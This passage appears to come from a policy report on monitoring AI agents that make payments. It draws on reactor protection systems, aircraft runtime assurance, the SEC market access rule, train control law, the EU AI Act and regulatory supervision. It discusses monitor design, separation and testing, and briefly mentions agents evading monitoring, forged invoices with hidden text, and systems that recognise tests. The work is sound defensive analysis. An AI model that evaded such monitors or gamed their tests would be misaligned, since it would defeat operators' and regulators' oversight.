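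How often models fail together varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in one mathematics set, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. An operator therefore has to test its own agent and monitor together on the cases that matter to it, rather than rely on a general figure.

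All these experiments used test questions or claims with known answers, not live payments, and many of the models are now out of date, so the results cannot give the value of β for a particular bank. They do show that an operator should not assume β is zero just because different companies made the models. A better safeguard is a check that does not depend on a language model's reading of the invoice, such as comparing account numbers or telephoning the supplier on a number already on file.

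### Separation in nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators face the same problem. A reactor has a control system, which adjusts its power in normal operation, and a protection system, which shuts it down when a measurement passes a limit. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (1997) quotes the rule for separating them, Criterion 24. The remaining equipment must still meet every requirement for protection if any part of the control system fails, or if any part the two systems share fails or goes out of service. The rule also limits connections between the systems but does not forbid them.

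Other criteria deal with the protection system's own failures. Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity, such as components that work on different principles, as far as is practical. Criterion 23 requires the system to fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or becomes disconnected. A further regulation covers the possibility that the protection system does not work at all. It requires pressurised-water reactors, a common type, to have separate equipment that starts the backup water supply and stops the turbine. This equipment must differ in design from the main shutdown system at every stage from the sensor's output to the final device.

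Software made diversity more important because identical programs can share an error. Where a common fault could disable a safety function, the NRC's policy in the 1997 document required a different means of performing that function or another suitable function. A lower-grade system could serve as the alternative if its quality was sufficient. The IAEA similarly says that reactors with digital protection often use backup systems of a different design. The NRC's 2025 draft guide adds that faults must not spread through data links, and that hardware allowing data to travel in only one direction is an acceptable way to control access.

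The wording of these criteria may change because the NRC is revising its regulations wholesale, and *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* is one of the resulting proposals. The reasoning would still apply to a bank. The bank's monitor would run on a separate server, under a separate login, and could still block payments if the agent's server crashed or an intruder took over that server. The agent could send requests to the monitor but not change the monitor's rules. A simple daily cap enforced by the payment system might serve as the lower-grade backup.

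A reactor's protection system has an easier task than the bank's monitor, though. It measures quantities such as pressure and water level, and engineers know which values are dangerous. The bank's monitor has to judge whether an email is misleading, which no instrument can measure.

### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Runtime assurance lets aviation engineers use a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. This controller, which may include machine learning, normally flies the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the conditions in which it can fly safely. If so, a switch transfers control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. They also verify the monitor and the switch, but not the complex controller, because the aircraft should remain safe whatever that controller does. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, sets out the method for aircraft.

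US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the complex controller. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the ground. If the pilot has almost run out of room to recover, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the aircraft up and then returns control.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. The monitor must act while the simple controller can still recover, which is well before the aircraft reaches the limit. For example, an aircraft descending at 100 metres a second might need 300 metres to pull up. If the monitor and switch take half a second, the aircraft loses another 50 metres, so the handover has to begin at least 350 metres above the ground, plus a margin for error. If the monitor switches much earlier, it will keep interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose.

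A bank can apply the same calculation to money. The imaginary bank loses another £100,000 during the two minutes it takes to shut down its faulty agents. To stay within a £1 million limit, it must begin the shutdown when losses reach £900,000, or earlier if its running total is out of date. Its simple controller could be an ordinary program that pays only invoices matching an existing order and a known account. Staff would handle the unusual invoices, but the business could run on this program for a few days.

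Sharma and Pursiainen describe similar international guidance. A 2024 technical report covers safety functions that contain no AI, placed around equipment that AI controls. Another 2024 document covers the transfer of control and ways to verify that a system remains controllable. The method works only if the designer can write down which conditions are safe and build a simple controller that keeps the system within them.

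### Choosing the safe state

The safe state is the condition the system enters when the monitor stops it, chosen so that stopping does not itself cause harm. Reaching it usually takes more than switching the system off. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat and needs cooling, an aircraft has to keep flying, and a power grid must keep balancing supply and demand every second. In each case, engineers have a fairly short list of physical conditions to maintain.

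A general-purpose agent has no such list. It may pay an invoice, edit a contract and restart a server within an hour, and an action that is safe in one task may be harmful in another. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can leave the work in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. For example, an agent moving customer records to a new database might be stopped after it has deleted the old copies but before anyone has checked the new ones. Some of an agent's work will be in other companies' systems, where the operator cannot undo it. Other people or agents may already be relying on what it has done.

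One solution is to define a safe state for each tool the agent can use, rather than one for the agent as a whole. For the imaginary bank, the list might begin like this:

| Tool | Possible safe state | Harm if it lasts too long |
|---|---|---|
| Paying suppliers | Queue new payments; ordinary software pays wages that staff have already approved | Late fees and interrupted deliveries |
| Sending email | Save outgoing messages as drafts | Missed deadlines |
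| Editing customer records | Finish or undo the current change, then allow reading only | Staff work from outdated records |
| Managing servers | Keep the last settings that worked | Nobody responds to a new fault |

The last column matters because every safe state has a time limit. The bank can queue payments for an hour with little trouble, but queuing them for a week might put a small supplier out of business. Staff have to fix the fault or take over the work before the time limit runs out.

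The designer also has to decide what happens if the monitor fails. Under the principle in Criterion 23, the gateway should refuse payments when it cannot reach the monitor. For a system that balances a power grid and cannot safely wait, the better default may be to continue within narrow preset limits.

### Holding one action while others continue

Stopping the whole agent because of one odd invoice would be expensive, and if it happened often enough, staff would want to switch the monitor off. Industrial engineers distinguish two safeguards that help here. According to *Trips and Interlocks*, a guide on the engineering website Instrumentation Tools, an interlock prevents a single hazardous action, while a trip takes the equipment to a safe state. An interlock releases by itself once the hazard has passed, but a trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it.

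To hold one payment, the gateway must identify the other steps that depend on it. Suppose it holds the payment for invoice A. The agent's plan may include marking A as paid, emailing the supplier a confirmation and updating the cash forecast. These steps use the result of the payment, so they wait too. Paying invoice B, which is from another supplier, uses none of those results, so the agent can go ahead. Software can trace these links only if the system records them. For example, if the agent reads a figure from a spreadsheet that an earlier step changed, the log has to include both the change and the read.

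Two actions can also depend on the same money. If the bank has £1 million available and holds a payment of £300,000, the gateway should treat only £700,000 as free. Otherwise the agent may spend the full £1 million on other invoices, and the held payment will fail when someone approves it.

The gateway should repeat its checks before releasing a held payment, because a colleague may have paid invoice A by hand during the hold. The bank also needs a rule for holds that nobody answers. Cancelling the payment after a day is safer than sending it, provided someone tells the supplier.

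When the agent itself is faulty, the monitor should suspend all its actions rather than hold them one at a time. At Knight, the router was faulty, and staff who examined its orders one by one would never have caught up. The bank could set the gateway to count its holds and suspend all payments if, say, five invoices in an hour carry changed account numbers. An employee would then have to find the cause before resetting the gateway.

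### Who can change the limits or switch the monitor off

Someone must be able to update the monitor when suppliers change banks or the business grows, and engineers must be able to take it out of service for repairs. Neither the agent nor the employees whose work the monitor delays should have permission to do either. If the payments team can raise the daily cap, it will be tempted to do so to meet month-end deadlines.

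Tightening the controls on an agent should be easier than loosening them. Any employee on duty should be able to lower a limit or stop the agent, since a mistake causes only some delay. Raising a limit or disabling a check should require two people, at least one from outside the team that benefits. Temporary changes should expire automatically, because people forget to reverse them.

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the NRC required nuclear plants to indicate automatically whether safety systems are working or bypassed, so nobody has to remember to report it. A bank could copy this at little cost by showing the monitor's status on the screen of every employee who relies on it. Criterion 21 also requires that engineers be able to test the protection system while the reactor runs, and that removing one component for repair still leaves enough in service. To match this, the bank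 would need a second monitor that takes over during maintenance, and would test the system with a harmless forged invoice after each change of settings. Such a test would have revealed that Knight's limit was not connected to anything.

An operator has less control over a monitor on the developer's servers. The developer may update it overnight, so a payment that the monitor held on Monday may go through on Tuesday. The operator should require notice of updates in its contract and have its own staff repeat the tests when notice arrives.

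## Requiring a built-in monitor by law

An operator that installs a careful monitor may lose business to one that doesn't. Before 2011, some US stockbrokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no checks on the way. Other brokers thought this "naked" access was too risky to offer. The SEC introduced a rule against the practice in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), where it feared that competition would push these more cautious brokers to offer it anyway. By one estimate, naked access already made up 38% of daily share trading in the United States.

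A law can relieve that pressure by requiring every operator to install a monitor. Lawmakers then have to define what counts as a monitor, and many operators will build only what the definition requires.

### What the law must specify

The SEC's rule, usually called the market access rule, is a good model because it is short, at about two pages of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The table compares its provisions, as the SEC explained them, with clauses that a legislator might write for AI agents that make payments.

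| What the law must specify | Market access rule | Possible clause for payment agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Brokers with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system, even when trading for themselves | Any business whose agents can send payments |
| What the monitor must block | Orders over a preset credit or capital limit, apparent errors, duplicates and forbidden trades | Payments over a preset total, to unapproved accounts or for invoices already paid |
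| Response time | No figure, but the check comes before the order goes out | Check before the payment leaves; staff can stop all agents within two minutes |
| Separation | The broker may not rely on tools built or run by the customer whose orders they check | The agent cannot edit the monitor's rules or the supplier file |
| Control of settings | The broker alone | Named staff outside the payments team |
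| Records | A written description of the controls, records of each review, and immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Every held payment, change of settings and period out of service |
| Testing | A review at least once a year, certified by the chief executive | Unannounced trials by an outside tester |
| Penalty for disabling it | None in the rule itself; the SEC relies on its general powers | A fine larger than the saving, and no agent payments while the monitor is off |

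A check before the action is safer than a response deadline measured in seconds when nobody can undo the harm. The SEC described a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. In two minutes it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million, and a rule that gave brokers two minutes to respond would let all of them through. A payments law may need a deadline as well, because small wrong payments can each pass the check and continue until someone shuts the agents down.

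Penalties have to provide more of the deterrent when the losses fall on other people. Knight Capital, by contrast, bore its own trading loss, and its $12 million penalty added little to that deterrent.

Deciding who is covered is harder for AI than for stockbroking, because several companies help to build and run one agent. Reed and colleagues suggest keeping the main responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI, and giving its suppliers duties that reflect their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. The SEC faced a smaller version of this problem, because a broker that provides access to the market may not know the investor behind an order, while a second broker does. The rule lets the first broker hand certain checks to the second by written contract, including checks for market manipulation. The first broker must investigate the second beforehand, keep reviewing its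 work and remain responsible for the result. It cannot hand over the credit and capital limits. Under a similar rule for AI, the bank in the earlier examples could pay its model's developer to look for hidden text in invoices, but would still be responsible for a payment that went to a thief.

### Naming a device or naming a result

A law can require operators to install particular equipment or to prevent particular accidents. American railways have worked under both kinds of rule. In 1947 the federal regulator ordered railways that ran trains at 80 miles an hour or more to install one of three devices: an automatic stop, automatic train control, or an in-cab display of the track signals. The Congressional Research Service recounts this history in its 2018 report *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

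An inspector can easily check whether a train has a particular device, but the device may not prevent the accident that eventually happens. In December 2013 a commuter train entered a 30-mile-an-hour curve in the Bronx at 82 miles an hour and derailed, killing four people. The line's automatic equipment, which the railway had designed to keep trains apart, did not limit a train's speed when no other train was near.

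Congress took the other approach in 2008, when it defined positive train control as a system designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by excessive speed, trains entering a work zone, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position (U.S. Code, 2008). The definition does not mention radios, sensors or brakes, and equipment that only kept trains apart would not meet it.

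A law that names a result can leave companies unsure whether they comply. The SEC's rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and, "where appropriate", limits tailored to particular shares or sectors. One firm commenting on the draft called the second requirement vague and worried about breaking it by accident. The SEC kept the wording so that a broker serving small investors could have different controls from one serving high-speed traders. Its examiners therefore must judge whether a limit suits the firm, which takes more skill than checking that a limit exists.

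For AI agents, the law should probably specify by default the result a monitor must achieve, not its design, because monitor designs are changing quickly. The result has to be specific enough to test, such as "no payment to an account missing from the approved file", which an examiner can check in an afternoon. If the law instead required "effective oversight", two examiners could disagree for months about whether a system complied. The law could still require a few devices that would be useful with almost any design, such as a way to cut off an agent's access without the agent's cooperation.

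### The market access rule: 22 months from proposal to full force

The SEC published its draft in January 2010, a little over three months before the flash crash, and received 47 letters about it. Nearly all supported the aim, and the disagreements were about who should run the checks.

Some firms wanted exchanges to run the checks, since an exchange could apply the same ones to every order it received. The SEC gave the duty to brokers instead. Brokers could use an exchange's software, but only they could set the limits, and they had to test the software rather than accept the exchange's assurances. Other firms argued that large customers already had excellent controls. The SEC answered that relying on those controls would leave customers to police themselves. Customers may add stricter limits, but the broker's own checks have to use technology developed independently of the customer. Even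 a separately owned supplier does not count as independent if it has a business relationship with the customer that could interfere with its work.

This argument is weaker when a broker trades with its own money, because "direct and exclusive control" then gives the monitor to the firm that creates the risk. The rule stops customers from policing themselves but lets brokers do so, with examiners checking afterwards. A law that gave a bank exclusive control over the monitor of its own payment agent would have the same weakness.

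The rule requires brokers to calculate a customer's exposure from orders sent rather than trades completed, because a fast program can send far too many orders before the first ones go through. Brokers may discount orders that are unlikely to lead to a trade if they have a sound model for it. A broker that gives a customer a $1 million limit across five exchanges can set $200,000 at each one, but it cannot move unused allowance from one exchange to another. The bank could divide a daily limit among five agents in the same way. Their total spending would stay within the limit even if their monitors could not communicate, although a busy agent might have payments blocked while others had allowance left.

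The SEC estimated that 1,375 firms would pay a total of $114.4 million at first and $112.9 million a year afterwards, or about $83,000 per firm at first and $82,000 a year afterwards. Several firms and trade groups thought this was far too low. Their own estimates for the technology ranged from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year for one firm. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most firms already complied or nearly did.

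That reply later looked optimistic. Firms were supposed to comply by 14 July 2011, but that June the SEC postponed the credit and capital limits to 30 November, along with all the requirements for bonds and similar securities. Three industry groups had told it that many brokers lacked such limits and that building them was complicated. The groups had an interest in delay, but the SEC accepted their account. Even with the delay, the whole process took only 22 months from the published draft.

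The SEC had also expected the checks to slow orders down and make trading more expensive. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that orders did slow down and some strategies that relied on speed left the market, but trading became cheaper. With fast traders slowed, firms whose business is to continually offer to buy and sell shares had more time to update their prices before anyone took advantage of old ones, so they could offer better terms.

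A bank should not expect the same benefit, because nobody competes on speed to exploit its invoices. The finding does show that an industry can misjudge both whether a monitor will do harm and how large its effect will be. It does not measure how many accidents the checks prevented, and Knight Capital failed eight months after the last part of the rule came into force.

### Positive train control: 12 years from law to completion

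On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran into a freight train at Chatsworth in California, killing 25 people. The commuter train's driver had apparently missed a red signal while texting. Congress was already considering a rail safety bill, which became law 34 days after the crash. The law gave railways until the end of 2015 to install positive train control on main lines that carried passengers and on busy freight lines that carried gases poisonous to inhale.

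In its 2015 report *Positive Train Control*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, said that 20 of the 29 railways it reviewed expected to have the system in place one to five years after the legal deadline. Two months before that deadline, Congress moved it to the end of 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the railway regulator also had to give railways that met certain criteria until the end of 2020. GAO reported that four railways had finished by the end of 2018 and that no others had finished a year later.

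The Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the safety regulator, announced on 29 December 2020 that the system was working on all 57,536 route miles that required it. Forty-one railways had met the extended deadline with two days left.

Each railway could choose its own equipment, but much of the difficulty came from a requirement that its locomotives work with the system of any other railway whose track they used. By the end of 2019, only 17 of the 31 railways with this obligation had made their systems work with even one other company's. Radio frequencies were scarce in cities, and GAO found that problems with software and suppliers grew worse as many railways rushed to finish at the same time. A single deadline for every bank and hospital that uses agents could cause a similar backlog. Starting with the riskiest uses would spread out the work and reveal faults in the standard equipment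 before everyone had bought it.

The regulator put the full cost at about $14 billion, or roughly $240,000 for each mile of route. Federal grants and loans provided about $3.4 billion. In 2004 the regulator had calculated that the cost would exceed the direct safety benefits, though it expected the technology to become cheaper. The benefits were limited partly because most rail-related deaths are of trespassers or people at road crossings, who made up 95% of the 7,695 deaths in the ten years to February 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service. Seventy-five of the dead were passengers, and collisions and derailments caused only some of those deaths.

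Positive train control prevents accidents. Investigators concluded that it would have prevented the May 2015 derailment in Philadelphia, which killed eight passengers. But the Congressional Research Service suggested that sensors at road crossings, connected to the trains' brakes, might improve safety more, and the 2008 law did not require them. A legislature that acts within weeks of a disaster tends to require protection against that kind of disaster. Before requiring monitors for AI agents, a legislature would do better to list the likely harms by frequency and severity, as an operator should.

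The limits on who was covered also let companies avoid the requirement. A freight line needed the system only if it carried the poisonous gases, so companies could send those cargoes by another route. In 2012 the regulator agreed to exempt lines that would carry neither passengers nor such cargo by the end of 2015, which by one estimate removed 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles of track. Rerouting may have reduced the risk or only moved it. A law that covered only agents' payments above £10,000 would similarly encourage companies to split a £30,000 payment into four to avoid the monitor.

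### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act comes closest to a general legal requirement for oversight of AI while it runs. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system's level of autonomy does not by itself determine whether it is high-risk. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives a system that monitors water pressure as an example of a safety component. An AI monitor that protects a pumping station may therefore be high-risk itself and subject to those duties, but the preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

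The following three articles probably do not cover the bank's payment agent. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The bank would still have to follow data protection and financial law, but it could lose millions through the agent.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. For most systems the article does not list which events to record, so the developer has to decide whether to record every step an agent takes or only its final action.

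Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves strangely, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The oversight measures must match the system's risk and autonomy. The developer can build them in, leave them for the operator to carry out, or do both.

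**Article 26** covers the operator, which the Act calls the deployer. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the developer's instructions for monitoring, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in existing financial law. For large companies, fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

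The Act originally applied these duties to the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, the duties would begin once supporting standards were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as machinery, the latest date would be 2 August 2028. The proposal is not law, so an operator should check the current consolidated text of the Act for the date that applies to it.

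The standards matter because a developer that follows an approved one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. A single draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that it was still a working draft in early 2026 and had not reached public consultation. The European standards bodies aimed to complete the set in the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to publish six of the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable vote. The Commission's AI Office had issued no guidance specific to agents. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

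### What the Act leaves open

Of the eight items in the table above, the Act is fairly clear about who is covered, and it provides for records and fines. It does not set a response time in seconds, require the monitor to run separately from the system, state who may change the monitor's settings, or require a check before each action. A developer might supply a dashboard and a stop button, and the operator might assign a trained employee to watch. That could be good oversight for a pump that wears out over weeks, but the employee would be too late to stop an agent that can empty an account in a minute.

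An authority could object that such oversight does not meet Article 14, which requires oversight to be "effective" and to match the agent's autonomy. But the operator would learn this only from the authority or a court, possibly after the harm had occurred.

Some people already read Article 14 more strictly. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on one of the Commission's discussion sites, argues that every consequential action by an agent needs its own recorded decision to allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. The post accepts that the Act does not prescribe any technical design. Its example is an agent permitted to read, export and delete data. Each action looks harmless, but together they can amount to theft. Remy Wehrung replied that the more important question is why anybody gave one agent all three permissions.

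An operator should first remove permissions that an agent doesn't need. Many agents will still need risky combinations of permissions, and the example shows that a monitor for these agents must check each action in light of the earlier steps. The post is not an official interpretation, and it promotes an open-source monitoring tool, so an operator should treat it as an argument about the Act, not as a statement of what regulators will demand.

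### When the operator loosens the monitor

A monitor that complies with the law when it is installed may be nearly useless a year later, because every false alarm costs the operator money and the quickest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the limit that triggers them.

*Market Access Rule*, published by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, lists problems its examiners have found. Some firms set limits unreasonably high for their type of business. Others let staff change limits during the day without approval, and did not make sure that temporary increases ended. Some exempted whole types of order from their price checks. FINRA does not say how many firms were involved, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are, but giving brokers exclusive control of the settings, as the rule does, clearly makes such problems possible.

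Firms should lock the settings but keep a way to raise limits as the business grows. FINRA recommends a formal process for requesting and approving temporary increases, and automated controls that then return limits to their old values. Staff who release a held order should write down why, and a separate supervisor should review their reasons.

In 1937, Congress went further with railways, requiring them to get the regulator's permission for any change to their signals. A similar rule for AI monitors would delay repairs and improvements, so the law might require permission, or at least a report to the regulator, only for changes that make the monitor less strict.

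### When the device recognises the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by attaching measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

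The official test was easy to recognise because it followed a published routine in a laboratory. A test of a payment monitor could have the same fault if the examiner always sent forged invoices from the same address, or in the last week of March, when the operator might tighten the limits. A pass could also be misleading even if nobody meant to cheat. If the supplier uses the examiner's old invoices to improve the monitor, it may get much better at catching those invoices but not new ones.

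Outside testing solves this problem if the tester works under ordinary conditions. The EU began requiring on-road emissions tests for new car models in 2017. At the bank, a tester could open an account as a real supplier, trade normally for some months and then send an invoice with changed bank details. The payments team would not be warned, but a few senior staff would know in advance so that they could recover the money if the monitor failed. The tester should also write new cases each time and keep them from the company that supplies the monitor.

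### When the rule preserves an old design

The 1947 railway order shows how long a technical rule can last. In 1983 the regulator reviewed its signal requirements and found no compelling reason to change the speed at which they applied. In 2008 the line at Chatsworth still had none of the three devices.

A law that names a result rather than a technology can still lock operators into early technology. The 2008 law allowed railways to install a more capable system, communications-based train control, which would also have let them run more trains and use less fuel. The Congressional Research Service found that no US railway was installing it, because it cost more and would have made the deadline harder to meet. Railways that have just spent billions on one system are unlikely to replace it soon. An early deadline for AI monitors could similarly commit operators to whichever products were on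 sale that year.

Periodic revision can limit the damage. The legislature could put the required results in the statute, leave the technical details to a standard, and require a review of that standard every two years. If nobody completed the review, the technical details could lapse while the duty to prevent the harm remained. The EU similarly divides requirements between the Act and its standards, but its experience shows that standards can arrive after the law that depends on them. Revision also penalises operators that complied early if they have to rebuild each time. A new standard could let them keep an older monitor for a fixed period if it still passes the current tests.

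## Giving the monitoring to a regulator

Firms that control their own monitors can loosen them, as FINRA's examiners found among US brokers. One remedy is to have a regulator do the monitoring, since a regulator loses no sales when a payment is held up. How well this works depends on how the regulator gets its information.

### Four ways for a regulator to watch

| Arrangement | What the regulator sees | How soon | What it can order |
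|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic reports | Totals and explanations prepared by the firm | Weeks or months later | Repairs, fines and limits on future business |
| Live data feed | Agreed measurements from every connected firm | Seconds to hours, if a person or program is watching | Whatever the law allows; the feed adds no power |
| Staff on site | Records, meetings and equipment, including things nobody thought to report | Often the same day | Usually nothing on the spot; head office can order a shutdown |
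| Delegation to company employees | What those employees pass on | Employees may know at once, the regulator perhaps never | Employees can refuse approval; the regulator can withdraw the delegation |

Even with excellent information, a regulator can only ask a firm to stop an activity unless a statute gives it the power to order a stop. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, has such a power. In urgent cases, it can impose a requirement on a firm with immediate effect, such as ceasing a type of business.

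### What periodic reports miss

A supervisor who investigates a failure wants to know why it happened and whether it will happen elsewhere. Reed and colleagues argue that AI agents make both questions hard to answer. An agent may act differently when given the same task again, and its explanation of what it did may be unrelated to the real cause. The supervisor can therefore learn little from one failure about what the same agent, or a similar one at another bank, will do next.

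This argument is a little too strong. A bank can give its agent the same forged invoice a thousand times and count how often the agent pays it. However, the bank needs the original invoice, the agent's records and the same version of the model to do this. The developer may have withdrawn that version before the annual report is due.

Reed and colleagues want supervisors to have access to logs, test results and system documentation while an agent is running. They also want clear escalation routes and, possibly, authority to suspend the system. They accept that only software could keep up with this much material, and that training may teach some agents to evade monitoring. Firms may also resist, because evidence of bias that a bank gathered for the FCA could be used against it under data protection law and the EU's AI Act.

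This case for live supervision is legal and technical, and includes no measurement of whether it prevents more harm. Research on air pollution provides some evidence about what happens between inspections. Under the US Clean Air Act, many monitoring sites measured particles in the air only one day in six, on a schedule the government published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou compared those days with the others, using satellite data collected independently of the schedule. Pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days, and the gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of breaking the legal limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped to lower pollution on those days.

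An average of 1.6% is small, and reducing a city's pollution for a day requires many people to cooperate. But a bank would need only a few minutes to change its agent's settings for a reporting week. If a regulator can examine only a sample of an agent's work, it should choose the days itself and not announce them.

### What a live feed changes

Reported figures can change a great deal when the people under scrutiny no longer supply them, as happened with air pollution in China. Local officials had reasons to report clean air and, before automation, opportunities to alter the readings. The national government then introduced automatic monitors, on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone and colleagues made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after the changes. Reported concentrations of PM10,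 a measure of small particles, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

The air is unlikely to have become so much dirtier on the day each city automated, so the earlier figures were probably too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose afterwards, which suggests that the false figures had led people to take too few precautions.

A feed from a bank would be harder to trust than one from a pollution monitor, which measures a physical quantity with equipment the government can inspect. The bank's own software would write the agent's log. If the bank also decided what to record as an error, its figures could be misleading even if they arrived every second instead of every quarter. The regulator should therefore define the measurements and compare some of them with records held elsewhere, such as those of the payment network or the banks that received the money.

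### The Mills Review's proposal for the FCA

Mills recommended in July 2026 that the FCA move towards continuous supervision. Firms now typically gather evidence and submit reports, and supervisors compare these with the rules and ask further questions. Under the proposal, firms would supply structured data on outcomes, and AI tools would look for patterns across firms in near real time. These tools might search trading orders for market abuse, combine complaints from many firms, or identify services that depend on the same model.

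The FCA's own agents would also sort firms' submissions, test their evidence and draft requests for information. Human supervisors would still decide whether to intervene. Mills describes five levels of autonomy and would stop the FCA's agents at the fourth, where software prepares an action and a person authorises it. At the fifth, software acts within agreed limits while a person watches.

Mills expects the quality of firms' data to be a major difficulty. Large firms may be able to connect their agents to the FCA's fairly soon, while small ones may need simpler connections or more time. The FCA would also have to decide which problems are serious enough to pursue, because a regulator that reacts to every anomaly could discourage firms from taking reasonable risks.

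Some of the important information belongs to companies that the FCA does not ordinarily supervise, such as model developers and cloud providers. Britain has a separate regime for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates these suppliers, which must then submit annual self-assessments and take part in exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the main model developers to become candidates for designation, but warn that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies. Annual self-assessments would also have the weaknesses of any periodic report.

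### One model update at forty banks

Mills argues that when a widely used model changes, the effect each firm notices may be too small to prompt action. A simple calculation shows how much combining the firms' data can help.

Suppose 40 banks use agents built on the same model, and the agents at each bank make about 200 minor errors a day, such as charging a fee twice. If errors occur at random, the daily count at one bank typically varies by the square root of 200, or about 14. The developer then updates the model, and errors rise by 5%. Each bank now has about 210 errors a day, which is within its normal variation. The total for all 40 rises from 8,000 to 8,400, which is easy to see because the total normally varies by only about 89.

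If an alarm is triggered when errors exceed their usual level by three times the normal variation, a single bank would need about 18 days of data to detect the change, while a regulator with data from all 40 would need about 11 hours. Both figures are optimistic because real errors are not entirely random. For example, payday might raise them at every bank.

The developer knows when it updated the model but not which customers paid twice. The banks could in principle pool their records through an industry body. A regulator is better placed because it can require competing banks, including unwilling ones, to supply their data in the same format.

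Eleven hours is still much longer than a built-in stop would take. The imaginary bank that loses £50,000 a minute would lose £33 million in that time. A faster data connection would not help much, because most of the delay comes from waiting for enough errors to accumulate. Supervisors would then need more time to find the cause and decide which agents to suspend.

Software could order a suspension without waiting for people to decide, but a false alarm might then suspend a service at 40 banks for no reason. If the regulator tracked 100 measures and tested each once a day, chance alone would produce about one false alarm a week. Mills is therefore probably right to leave these decisions to people. While they decide, a gateway at each bank can hold individual payments.

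### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Its regulations give them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the plant from warning its staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors can therefore notice things that no one would put in a report or a data feed, such as a supervisor who discourages questions. To keep inspectors from becoming too close to the plant's staff, the NRC limits their time at one site, in recent years to a maximum of seven years.

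These inspectors do not operate the reactor. The protection system shuts it down in an emergency, and the NRC itself issues any order to close the plant. A regulator's employee stationed at a bank could learn a lot about its payment agents but would be too slow to stop them from paying a forged invoice.

Even with inspectors on site, a regulator can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to contain the pressure. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had received information about the leak but did not recognise its significance.

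The NRC had also drafted an order in 2001 requiring the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of that year. Although the agency had inspectors at the plant, it then let the owner keep the plant running until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that a wish to reduce the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without action

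On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure seven weeks later.

Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners had identified weaknesses in how it managed the risk of rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but did not issue a formal finding on them until November 2022. They had also been preparing an enforcement action since the summer before the bank failed, but had not yet issued it.

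Supervisors detected at least some of the problems early enough, but took too long to decide what to do. Barr's review found that they had come under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. It also criticised them for failing to recognise how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew. Barr was reviewing the Federal Reserve's own work and blamed part of the failure on policies adopted under a predecessor, so his division of blame warrants some caution, though the dates of the findings are less open to dispute.

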